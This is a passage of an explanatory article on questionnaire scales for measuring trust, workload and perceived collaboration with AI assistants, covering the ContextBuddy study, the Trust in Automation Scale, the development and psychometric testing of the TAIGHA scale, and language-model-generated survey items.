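# Questionnaire scales for measuring trust, workload and perceived collaboration with AI assistants

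## What do these questionnaires measure?

A questionnaire scale is a set of statements or questions that people rate, and researchers combine the ratings into a score. In studies of AI assistants, researchers use these scales to measure how much a person trusts the assistant, how taxing the work was, whether the assistant felt like a partner, and how clear its workings seemed. No instrument records these experiences directly. The methods come largely from psychology and human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Some of the best-known scales are older than the AI systems they are now used to rate.

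Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) used two such scales in *ContextBuddy*. ContextBuddy is an AI assistant for security analysts, who decide whether an alert on a computer network signals an attack. Each alert comes with dozens of measurements, and the assistant suggests which ones to look at. Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts under each of three conditions, choosing from six classes. After each condition, they rated ten statements about trust and eight about cognitive load.

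| Condition | Correct | Seconds per alert | Trust (1–7) | Cognitive load (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measurements shown | 65.4% | 187 | 5.23 | 3.53 |
| Only ContextBuddy's selection shown | 86.5% | 142 | 4.95 | 3.36 |
| Free to switch between the two | 65.4% | 183 | 4.94 | 3.88 |

People did far better with the selection, yet their average trust was slightly lower. This is weak evidence of a real difference in trust, because the gap is about a third of the typical spread between participants, there were only thirteen of them, and Singh and colleagues report significance tests for accuracy and time but not for trust or load. The condition with the highest load also always came last, when people may have been tired.

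### From ratings to a score

Trust is a construct, a quality that a scale is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly. Each of the ten statements is an item. Singh and colleagues took theirs from the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS), a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They dropped two items and reworded the rest, so that "The system is dependable" became "The AI is dependable". Participants answered from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Extremely"). A set of items like these, with ordered response options and one combined score, is a Likert-type scale.

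Five of the ten items, such as "The AI is deceptive" and "I am wary of the AI", are reverse-worded, so agreement signals less trust. Researchers reverse these ratings before scoring, so that 1 becomes 7, 2 becomes 6 and so on. *ContextBuddy* does not give its scoring rule. The usual rule is a plain average, which McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) used for the full TIAS in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*.

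Suppose a hypothetical participant rates the five negative items 2, 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the five positive ones 5, 5, 6, 5 and 3. Flipping the negative ratings turns them into 6, 7, 5, 4 and 6, and the average of all ten ratings gives a trust score of 5.2. If the researcher forgets to flip them, the score is 3.6, which makes a fairly trusting person appear sceptical.

Using several items instead of one reduces the effect of mistakes. Someone may misread "underhanded" or click the wrong number, but one wrong answer matters less when it is averaged with others. Several items can also cover more aspects of a multifaceted construct. Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) gave both reasons for excluding single-item studies from their review, *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

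A score can be unreliable or invalid. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a paper on how to assess trust measures, describes reliability as the extent to which a measure gives dependable, consistent results. More precisely, reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random measurement error, and researchers estimate it from how the items vary together. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. People can probably answer the item "I am familiar with the AI" very consistently, but it may not be a valid measure of trust, since a person may know a system well because it has often let them down.

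The load questionnaire in *ContextBuddy* has a similar problem. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert published it in 2017 to separate three kinds of load: the difficulty of the material itself, the effort wasted on poor presentation, and the effort that goes into understanding. Singh and colleagues report a single number. That number would rise if participants worked hard to grasp the overall context, which would please a designer, but also if they found it exhausting to hunt for information, which would be a concern.

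### Four constructs

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines **trust** as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help one reach one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability means that something is at stake, and Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, call trust effectively meaningless where nothing bad can happen. This is a problem for laboratory studies. The ContextBuddy participants classified alerts from a public dataset and had no network of their own at risk, so their ratings may not fully capture the kind of trust an analyst has on shift.

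The definition comes from work on human colleagues. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In their model, trust depends on three perceived qualities: ability (having the skills for the job), benevolence (meaning well by the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person accepts). Lee and See's counterparts for machines are performance (how well the automation works), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Ability applies easily to software. Kohn and colleagues are less sure about benevolence and integrity, since people may not see some machines as having either. The TIAS has an item on integrity, one of the two items that Singh and colleagues left out.

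Researchers have not settled on one definition of trust. Aquilino and colleagues reviewed 45 journal studies published before December 2023. Thirteen started from Mayer's definition and only a few from Lee and See's. Another thirteen gave no clear definition, so readers have to guess from the items what the score measures.

**Mental workload** is how much a person feels a task demands of their limited attention, memory and effort. *ContextBuddy* uses the term "cognitive load", which comes from research on learning and means nearly the same thing. Workload is often measured with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people give six ratings after a task. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people judge whether an AI's answers are true, used it with the S-TIAS, a three-item short form of the TIAS.

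**Perceived collaboration** is the sense of working with the AI towards a common goal, rather than operating it. On the Perceived Cooperativity Scale (PCS), users rate the AI as a cooperation partner, and on the Teaming Perception Scale (TPS), they rate the feeling of being a team. Perceived collaboration is separate from trust, as Mayer and colleagues argued about cooperation between people. For example, an employee may cooperate with someone they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

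**Perceived transparency** is how observable, understandable and predictable a system seems to its user. The Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale (SIPA) measures these qualities. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the person who brings bad news, so nobody brings bad news because everyone can predict the punishment.

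The word "perceived" matters in both names because an assistant's design doesn't show how participants experienced it. Singh and colleagues describe alert investigation as a teaming problem, and their assistant, ContextBuddy, showed charts of how each measurement counted for or against each class of attack. But neither of their two scales asked participants whether ContextBuddy felt like a teammate or whether the charts made sense to them.

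*The changing nature of human-AI relations* (2025), a review of 658 publications, describes a shift in the field from the term "interaction" with AI to "collaboration", and warns of jingle and jangle fallacies. A jingle fallacy is treating two things as the same because they share a name, and a jangle fallacy is treating one thing as two because it has two names. Questionnaires are prone to both, because a questionnaire's title may not match what its items measure.

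### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A system's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which is the user's assessment of those qualities. Many trust scales mix perceived trustworthiness with trust. For example, "The AI is reliable" is a judgement about the system, while "I can trust the AI" expresses an attitude influenced by such judgements, but both items count equally towards the same average.

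Reliance is the behaviour of following or using what the AI provides. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on an AI without trusting it. In the *ContextBuddy* condition with the best results, participants saw only the measurements that the assistant had picked, so they relied on its selection whatever they thought of it.

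Asking about reliance does not solve this problem. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) suggests that a minimal trust scale could consist of two questions, whether people trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice. The second question is closer to behaviour, but it still measures only what people say they would do.

The distinction matters in practice because more trust is not always better. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit. The goal is calibration, a level of trust that matches what the system can do. A questionnaire score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated. ContextBuddy working alone classified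 75% of the alerts correctly, and people who used its selection gave it 4.95 out of 7 for trust, but the scale provides no way to tell whether that rating is too high or too low for a system with that accuracy.

### A lasting disposition or a passing state

Some people trust more readily than others before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues call this propensity to trust and treat it as a stable trait. Questionnaires about trust in machines measure it with items such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". The TIAS measures trust in a particular system, and its score should change when the system behaves differently. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* summarises Hoff and Bashir's scheme, which divides trust into three layers: dispositional trust (the general tendency), situational trust (which depends on current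 circumstances) and learned trust (which comes from experience with the system).

McGrath and colleagues measured both people's propensity to trust machines and their trust in a particular system. The 270 participants answered the propensity questions first, then each read a short story about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed either well or badly. Trust was higher after stories of good performance, averaging 5.03 against 3.38 for the virtual assistant and 4.66 against 2.66 for the medical app. Propensity hardly differed between the groups, but this isn't evidence that it is stable, because people answered those questions before reading their randomly assigned story.

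Among people who read about a system that worked well, those with a higher propensity to trust also trusted the system more, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.67 for the three systems. Where the system had failed, the correlations were close to zero (between −0.09 and 0.15). A trusting disposition seems to matter as long as people have no reason to doubt the system. Kohn and colleagues likewise describe its influence as fading with experience.

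A study's wording determines whether it measures trust as a trait or as a state. Singh and colleagues told participants to rate this AI and its explanations on this task, not their trust in AI in general. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, uses both a general score, averaged over 11 items about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools", and a separate trust rating for each task. The general score is somewhere between trait and state, since it concerns a whole class of products that people may already know well.

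### Why researchers ask, and how often

If trust is an attitude, observing behaviour does not measure it directly, because behaviour has other causes. Bodily signals are also hard to interpret. Kohn and colleagues list skin conductance and heart rate as possible indicators of both trust and perceived risk. With questionnaires, they note, people may lack insight into their own attitudes, and a single rating misses changes in trust during an interaction. However, questionnaires are cheap and fit almost any task.

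*Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Ueno, Sawa and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires, according to Scharowski and colleagues. It is less clear how many questionnaires there are. Kohn and colleagues counted thirty types of trust measure, including behavioural and physiological ones, but McGrath and colleagues misreport these as 30 separate trust scales, with many single-item measures besides. Only sixteen of the thirty types are self-report. One of the sixteen is a catch-all for scales that researchers made up themselves, often a single question, and Kohn and colleagues found that these were the most used of all.

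*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) shows somewhat more consistent measurement, perhaps because it covers only the 128 most cited articles. Of these, 74 used standardised questionnaires and 35 used their own items. The scale by Jian and colleagues was the most common, appearing in 17 studies. Most of the other 51 sources were cited by only one or two studies each. Pairings like the one in *ContextBuddy* were rare. Only five of the 128 articles measured cognitive load as well as trust, and ten measured how transparent or explainable people found the AI.

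## How is a scale built and tested?

Researchers build a scale by turning a definition into many statements, discarding most of them, and checking whether people's answers to the rest fit the definition. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018) divide this work into nine steps in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, and note that some developers skip the step of testing whether the structure they found holds up in new data.

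One recent scale illustrates most of these steps and a few common shortcuts. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed ten items to measure how far people trust a piece of AI-generated health advice. A language model drafted the items, ten experts and 30 lay people judged them, and 385 people in the UK answered them after reading AI-generated advice.

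### Defining the construct

The definition comes first because it determines which items belong. The scale will miss part of the construct if the definition is too narrow, and will also measure neighbouring constructs if it is too loose. Boateng and colleagues also advise checking whether a suitable scale already exists. Kopka and colleagues considered the TIAS but thought its questions were too general for their purpose. Someone who has just read a few lines of medical advice can hardly tell whether the system "behaves in an underhanded manner". They also argued that the items in most existing scales are about the system's trustworthiness rather than the user's trust.

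TAIGHA's developers defined trust as willingness to follow an AI's health advice because you expect it to help you, and distrust as a protective stance of avoiding the advice because you expect it to harm you. Each has a cognitive side (what you expect to happen to your health) and an affective side (whether the advice leaves you comfortable or uneasy). The split between beliefs and feelings comes from McAllister's 1995 work on trust in organisations. The definition covers trust in one piece of advice, so the scale measures a temporary state rather than a general attitude to medical AI.

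Even a careful definition can turn out to be wrong. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, Kopka and colleagues described trust and distrust as "orthogonal", or uncorrelated. But participants' scores on the two correlated at −0.79, and the published version calls them "related".

### Writing the item pool

Items can come from theory and existing scales, or from interviews with the people the scale is for. Boateng and colleagues recommend using both. They also recommend starting with at least twice as many items as the final scale will have, while others recommend five times as many. The starting pool should be broader than the definition of what the scale measures, and it can include some doubtful items, because later steps can remove bad items but can't add missing ones.

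Ratings with two or three response options are less reliable than ratings with five to seven, and using more than seven adds little. Boateng and colleagues suggest five options for items that run from none of a quality to a lot of it, and seven for items that run between two opposites. TAIGHA uses five options.

Kopka and colleagues gave their definitions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, which generated 60 items, six times the final number. The items came from theory alone, without interviews with people who had asked an AI about their health. A program then compared the items' wording and cut them to 28 before any expert rated them.

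### Asking experts and lay people

Experts judge whether each item is relevant to the definition. In the TAIGHA study, they rated each item on a four-point scale, and the top two ratings counted as "relevant". An item's content validity index (CVI) is the share of experts who rate it relevant, so nine out of ten gives a CVI of 0.90.

Kopka and colleagues first removed eight items with a CVI below 0.80. The remaining 20 averaged 0.90, but all ten experts agreed on only nine of them, too few to meet the study's standard. So they also removed the ten items at exactly 0.80, leaving ten with an average of 0.99.

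With ten experts, each vote moves an item's CVI by 0.10, so one more favourable vote would have kept any of the ten items removed in that second cut. Boateng and colleagues prefer Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and want judges who are independent of the item writers. Kopka and colleagues found their experts through their own professional network, and four of the ten had done research on trust.

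The CVI also rates items one at a time, so it can miss gaps in the set. These are the ten items that survived, sorted here into beliefs and feelings by their wording:

| Subscale | Item | Belief or feeling | In the short form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice | Feeling | No |
| Trust | The AI provides advice that should lead to better health | Belief | No |
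| Trust | I feel a sense of trust toward the AI's advice | Feeling | No |
| Trust | I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice | Feeling | Yes |
| Trust | I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions | Belief | Yes |
| Distrust | I feel uncomfortable with the idea of following the AI's advice | Feeling | No |
| Distrust | I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks | Belief | Yes |
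| Distrust | I feel distressed about relying on the AI's advice | Feeling | No |
| Distrust | I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account | Feeling | Yes |
| Distrust | The idea of trusting this AI advice makes me uneasy | Feeling | No |

Four of the five distrust items are about feeling bad, and only one is about expecting harm, although the definition gave both equal weight. Someone who calmly believes the advice is dangerous could get a fairly low distrust score.

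Next, 30 lay people rated how clear the items were, and at least 28 found each item clear. This shows face validity, meaning that an item looks sensible to the people who will answer it. Boateng and colleagues recommend going further with cognitive interviews, in which 5 to 15 people think aloud as they answer, over two or three rounds. Clarity ratings don't reveal when people misread an item they are sure they understand. For example, someone might find "The AI provides advice that should lead to better health" clear, but answer it about AI in general instead of the advice they have just read.

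### The factor model

A large group of people then answers the items. Common rules of thumb are ten people per item, or 200 to 300 in total. Kopka and colleagues recruited 393 people online and excluded eight who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions of a patient and chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment and self-care. They then read advice that another OpenAI model, o3, had written for the case, chose again, and filled in the questionnaire.

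Factor analysis assumes that an unobserved factor, such as trust, influences the rating of every item that measures it:

**item = intercept + loading × factor + error**

The intercept is the expected rating from a person with average trust. The loading is how much the expected rating rises when trust rises by one unit, here one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average). The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a stray click.

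The item "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" had an average rating of 3.58 and a loading of about 0.82 rating points. A person whose trust is one standard deviation above average should therefore rate it about 4.4. If they answer 5, the error is about 0.6.

Researchers usually report standardised loadings, which can be compared across items. When an item depends on only one factor, its standardised loading is its correlation with that factor, and the squared loading is the share of the item's variation that the factor explains. This item's standardised loading is 0.89, so the trust factor explains about 79% of the variation in its ratings.

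In **exploratory factor analysis**, researchers let every item load on every factor and look for a pattern. They first decide how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, a computer generates random data with the same number of people and items, and researchers keep only the factors that explain more variation in the real data than the matching factors do in the random data. This guards against treating chance patterns as factors.

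Researchers then check the loadings. Boateng and colleagues call a loading below 0.30 inadequate because the factor explains less than 10% of the item's variation, and they note that many researchers keep only items with loadings of 0.40 or above. An item that loads on two factors has a cross-loading. For example, "I would want a doctor to check this advice" might reflect both low trust and high distrust. Researchers often drop such items because it is unclear which subscale they belong to.

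### Confirmatory factor analysis

In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state in advance which items belong to which factor. They usually set all other loadings, called cross-loadings, to zero. This makes the model testable, because it predicts how strongly any two items should correlate. Two items on the same factor with standardised loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For items on different factors, this product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors. In TAIGHA that correlation was −0.84, so a trust item and a distrust item that both load at 0.85 should correlate at about −0.61.

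Ideally, this test uses new participants. An exploratory analysis picks up quirks of the people who took part, so the resulting structure may fit the same people partly because of those quirks. Kopka and colleagues ran both the exploratory analysis and the test on the same sample. This is less of a problem here because the two-factor structure came from earlier research and they had chosen the ten items before collecting these answers. But the exploratory analysis adds little independent support, and they did not preregister the study, so readers cannot check which analyses they had planned.

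Fit indices summarise how well the predictions match the data. The table shows the best-known cut-offs, which Hu and Bentler proposed in 1999:

| Index | What it measures | Usual cut-off | TAIGHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | How much better the model fits than a baseline in which no items are related | At least 0.95 | 0.98 |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | How far the model misses per degree of freedom | At most 0.06 | 0.07 |
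| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | The typical gap between observed and predicted correlations | At most 0.08 | 0.03 |

The degrees of freedom count the separate ways the data could contradict the model, and TAIGHA's model has 34. Its RMSEA narrowly misses Hu and Bentler's cut-off, but Kopka and colleagues had set theirs at 0.08, so they counted it as a pass. They also tried a model with a single factor running from trust to distrust, which fitted clearly worse.

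These cut-offs are guidelines, because the indices react to more than mistakes in the model. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023) point out in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* that Hu and Bentler's numbers came from simulated data with three factors and five items per factor. A scale with one factor can't contain some of the mistakes those simulations tested, such as a missing correlation between factors. Sample size, the number of response options, the estimation method and the strength of the loadings also shift the indices. When a model is wrong, strong loadings tend to make its RMSEA and SRMR look worse, so a scale with weak items can pass more easily than one with good items. TAIGHA's loadings are very strong (0.80 to 0.90), so its RMSEA of 0.07 may well reflect only a small flaw.

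Groskurth and colleagues recommend cut-offs tailored to each study, which researchers can get by simulating data like their own. These can be much stricter than fixed cut-offs. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, 2024) calculates tailored cut-offs for 34 models. With one of its two methods, 14% of the models that could be evaluated passed on CFI, 14% on RMSEA and 33% on SRMR. With the other method, none passed on RMSEA.

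### Reliability

The most common estimate of reliability is Cronbach's alpha. *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* sets out its standardised version, which depends only on the number of items (k) and the average correlation between them (r).

**alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)**

Suppose 12 items, as many as in the TIAS, correlate at 0.55 on average. Alpha is then 6.6 / 7.05 = 0.94. With three such items, as many as in the S-TIAS, it is 1.65 / 2.10 = 0.79. The items are equally good in both cases, but random errors cancel out more in the longer scale. Boateng and colleagues report 0.70 as a common minimum and 0.80 to 0.95 as preferable, so a short scale can fall below the preferable range even when all its items are good.

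TAIGHA's five trust items correlate at 0.75 on average. The formula for alpha then gives 0.94, the same value that Kopka and colleagues report. The distrust items have an alpha of 0.93.

A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. If 12 items form two sets of six, with correlations of 0.70 within each set and zero between them, the average correlation is 0.32, which gives an alpha of 0.85. Most researchers would welcome that alpha, but a single score would mix two unrelated qualities. In TAIGHA, a milder real case, all ten items together have an alpha of 0.95, yet two factors fit the answers better than one. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, recommend factor analysis to find out how many dimensions a test has.

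Methodologists disagree about whether alpha assumes a single factor. Many say it does, but *To Check or Not to Check?*, a commentary on a checklist for analysing questionnaires, argues that alpha requires only that the items represent the wider set of items researchers could have asked. On either view, the value of alpha does not show how many factors there are.

A high alpha does not show validity either, because several versions of the same statement would correlate strongly whatever they measured. Repetition can raise alpha while making a scale worse, because near-duplicate items cover less of the construct. TAIGHA's distrust items cover feeling uncomfortable, distressed, tense and uneasy, which are close in meaning. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that such high correlations suggest a narrow measure.

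Another estimate, McDonald's omega, deals with a different weakness. Alpha is accurate only if every item reflects the construct equally strongly, which is rarely true in practice, according to the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*. Omega uses each item's own loading:

**omega = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of error variances]**

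With standardised loadings, an item's error variance is 1 minus its squared loading. For three items with loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, omega is 4.41 / 5.86 = 0.75, while alpha is 0.73. The gap is usually small when the loadings are similar, and TAIGHA's alpha and omega are the same to two decimal places for each subscale. Omega is only as accurate as the factor model used to calculate it, and neither omega nor alpha is evidence of validity.

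Both estimates come from a single sitting. Researchers can also measure test–retest reliability by giving the same people the scale twice and checking whether their scores are stable. This suits lasting traits better than temporary states. Kopka and colleagues did not do this for TAIGHA. If people completed it again after new advice, differences between their two scores would mix random error with real changes in trust.

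The four-item short form, the TAIGHA-S, has one belief item and one feeling item from each of the trust and distrust subscales. Each is the item of its type that correlated best with the rest of its subscale. Alpha is 0.88 for the two trust items and 0.84 for the two distrust items. Scores on each short subscale correlate at 0.96 with scores on the full one, but this figure is inflated because the same answers count towards both scores.

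The short form's perfect fit (CFI of 1.00, RMSEA of 0.00) is weak evidence that the model is right, because a model with four items and two factors has only one degree of freedom, which leaves almost nothing to test. A better check would be to give the four items alone to new people.

### Evidence of validity

Content validity comes from experts before the main study. Other evidence comes from how the scores relate to other things.

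**Convergent validity** means that scores agree with other measures of the same or a similar construct. TAIGHA's trust score correlated at 0.67 with the TIAS and at 0.53 with a questionnaire on general propensity to trust technology. Kopka and colleagues counted a correlation above 0.30 as evidence of a related construct and one above 0.90 as a sign that a new scale would be redundant. This range is generous because many attitudes to technology probably correlate above 0.30. People also filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, so a habit of agreeing with statements could have raised the correlations.

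**Discriminant validity** means that a scale's scores do not simply reflect something else. TAIGHA's scores correlated only weakly with how easy people found the text to read, with their confidence in their own abilities, and with four of the six NASA-TLX ratings. The strongest correlation, 0.25, was between distrust and mental demand. Kopka and colleagues left out the other two ratings, performance and frustration, because they expected these to be related to trust. The remaining comparisons were a fairly easy test, because few people would confuse trust with physical demand. A harder test would use a more closely related concept, such as satisfaction with the advice.

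A scale has **known-groups validity** if its scores differ between groups that should differ. McGrath and colleagues tested this by comparing stories about successful and failing AI systems. The TAIGHA study has no such test. A simple one would give some people sound advice and others obviously poor advice. If the flaw were hard to notice, similar scores could just mean that people had missed it.

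A scale has **criterion validity** if its scores relate to an outcome they should predict. For example, when participants had first disagreed with the AI, those with higher trust scores were somewhat more likely to change their decision to match its advice.

All this evidence comes from English-speaking people in the UK, about 60% of them with a university degree. Kopka and colleagues did not test measurement invariance, so it is unclear whether the scale works the same way in other groups.

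### Items written by language models

Language models make it easy to write items, so much of the work shifts to choosing between them. *Generative psychometrics via AI-GENIE* (Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino, 2026) describes an earlier project in which four psychologists reviewed thousands of items from GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model, and kept fewer than a hundred. The best items were as good as those written by experts, but finding them took nearly as much effort as writing items by hand.

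AI-GENIE, the method that Kopka and colleagues used, automates part of the selection:

1. A language model writes items for each part of a construct.
2. A second model turns each item into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar sentences have similar numbers.
3. The program removes items that nearly duplicate others.
4. It groups the rest into clusters by meaning. It repeats this many times on resampled data and drops items that keep moving between clusters.

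Finally, the program compares the clusters with the categories in the original prompt. For the 28 TAIGHA items that remained, the clusters matched the categories perfectly.

These steps analyse only the wording of the items. The program can check that trust items resemble each other and differ from distrust items, but not whether someone who agrees with one will agree with another. There is some evidence that meaning is a useful guide to people's answers. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues used five models to write questionnaires on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, and gave them to 4,964 people in the United States. For three of the models, every item grouped with the intended trait, and for the other two, only one or two items did not. However, people's answers still showed at least three redundancies in every questionnaire. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and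 the Big Five is an easy case because the training data probably contained many such questionnaires, whereas trust in AI-generated health advice is a much newer construct.

When Kopka and colleagues developed TAIGHA, the filter produced a perfect set of clusters, but they still removed 18 of the 28 items based on ratings from ten experts. They suggest that language models vary in their output and do not always follow instructions closely. Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues say that AI-GENIE tests only the internal structure of a scale. It does not replace expert judgement, cognitive interviews or comparisons with other measures.

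The filter can also remove good items before the experts see them. Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, generated 32,000 personality items and processed them with five embedding models. Each questionnaire had 40 items and covered every intended topic, so all looked complete. But questionnaires that differed only in the embedding model typically shared just 6 of their 40 items. In some cases, the filter removed every item on one part of a trait while the clusters matched the intended structure better than before.

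Kopka and colleagues used a single embedding model. The choice of model probably mattered less than in Brooks's study, because they kept nearly half of a small pool of items. But a different model might still have led them to show the experts different items.

Well-written items can also be poor at telling people apart. The clearest evidence comes from exams. In a study by Cummins and colleagues, discussed by Russell-Lasalandra and colleagues, lecturers rated AI-written questions about as highly as human-written ones, but the AI-written questions were easier and separated strong students from weak ones less well. Newer results are mixed. In *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, 13 of 30 dentistry questions written by Anthropic's model Claude were very easy, compared with 3 of 30 written by teachers, and Claude's questions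 again separated students less well. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, the AI's questions were also easier but separated students just as well.

On an attitude scale, a statement so mild that almost everyone agrees with it is like an easy question on a test. TAIGHA's trust items averaged between 3.55 and 3.78 out of 5, and Kopka and colleagues warn that the scale may not distinguish well between people with high trust. They suggest that their online participants may have trusted AI a lot. Mild wording could also produce high averages, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

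Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and García-Serna (2026), in *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, also warn of construct drift, where a model's fluent text blurs the distinction between related constructs. For instance, a model asked for items on trust might include statements about usefulness or satisfaction. They recommend a written definition, expert review and tests with people before anyone treats the items as a measure.

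Some researchers want to simulate the participants as well. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tests whether answers generated by language models reproduce the factor structures of scales. If they do, developers could discard weak items before paying for a survey. But Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues warn that simulated participants tend to vary less than real ones. Factor analysis and alpha depend on how answers vary from person to person, so simulated answers could misrepresent a scale's structure and reliability.

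## How is trust in a particular AI system measured, and is distrust its opposite?

The TIAS, the most common questionnaire for trust in a particular AI system, has seven statements that express trust and five that express distrust. Several teams have found that people's answers to the two sets do not mirror each other as closely as they would if distrust were the opposite of trust. They disagree about why, and about whether one score should still cover all 12 statements.

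### From a list of words to 12 statements

The TIAS appeared in 2000, but *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) had already described how the team built it. They wanted to start from what people mean by "trust" rather than from a researcher's own theory of it, as earlier questionnaires had.

In the first of three steps, seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. The students also wrote their own descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied more words, and the team ended up with a list of 96. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some had to think about people, some about automated systems, and some about trust in general. "Trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" were among the top five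 words for trust in all three groups.

Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs among the 15 most positive and 15 most negative words. Only ten of them did this with automated systems in mind. Jian and colleagues then used cluster analysis, which groups things by similarity, and wrote one statement for each of 12 groups of words. Some groups fit a machine better than others. For example, "The system is reliable" was written for a group that includes "friendship" and "love".

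The students judged familiarity to be unrelated to trust, and the item "I am familiar with the system" stayed on the list only because older questionnaires had used it. The larger group then placed familiarity among the five words closest to trust in automated systems, but when people compared words in pairs, it formed a group of its own. Later tests have repeatedly found this item to be the weakest of the 12.

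Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales (2025) note that people rated words, while the finished scale consists of statements. According to the reviewers, nobody reported how the words became statements or whether anyone tested the statements. They also suspect that the groups behind the items came from ratings of trust between people. The diagrams in the 1998 report give that impression, but its written description of the groups fits the list of items, so two diagrams may have the wrong labels. Jian and colleagues themselves called the scale "proposed" and asked for tests of whether scores fall, along with reliance, when a system gets worse.

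Jian and colleagues also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because the words that people rated as close to trust were almost exactly the words that others rated as far from distrust (correlations of −0.95 and −0.96). But these ratings are about the meanings of words. Happiness and sadness would look like opposites by the same method, since most people would say that "joy" belongs with happiness and not with sadness, yet a parent at a daughter's wedding may feel a good deal of both. To find out whether someone can trust and distrust the same AI, researchers need people's ratings of an actual system, which this study did not collect.

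### One score or two?

The original form puts the five negative statements first, and people rate all 12 statements from 1 to 7. The table shows the words each item is based on and the loadings Scharowski and colleagues found in an exploratory factor analysis after reversing the ratings of the negative statements. Blank cells stand for loadings of 0.20 or less.

| No. | Item | Words behind it | Trust factor | Distrust factor |
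|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is deceptive | Deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony, cheat | | 0.75 |
| 2 | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | Sneaky, steal | | 0.87 |
| 3 | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | Mistrust, suspicion, distrust | | 0.69 |
| 4 | I am wary of the system | Beware | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 5 | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | Cruel, harm | 0.32 | 0.53 |
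| 6 | I am confident in the system | Assurance, confidence | 0.92 | |
| 7 | The system provides security | Security | 0.92 | |
| 8 | The system has integrity | Honour, integrity | 0.84 | |
| 9 | The system is dependable | Fidelity, loyalty | 0.87 | |
| 10 | The system is reliable | Honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love | 0.88 | |
| 11 | I can trust the system | Entrust | 0.92 | |
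| 12 | I am familiar with the system | Familiarity | 0.56 | |

Some researchers reverse the five negative ratings and average all 12 into one trust score. Others leave the negative ratings as they are and average distrust (items 1 to 5) and trust (items 6 to 12) separately.

The choice matters most for people with mixed feelings. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but has learned to double-check its scientific references. Suppose this person averages 5.5 on the trust items and 5.5 on the distrust items. A newcomer with hardly any opinion of the chatbot might average 3 on trust and 2 on distrust. Both would get a single score of 4.25, although only the first person knows the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses.

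### A test with good and failing AI

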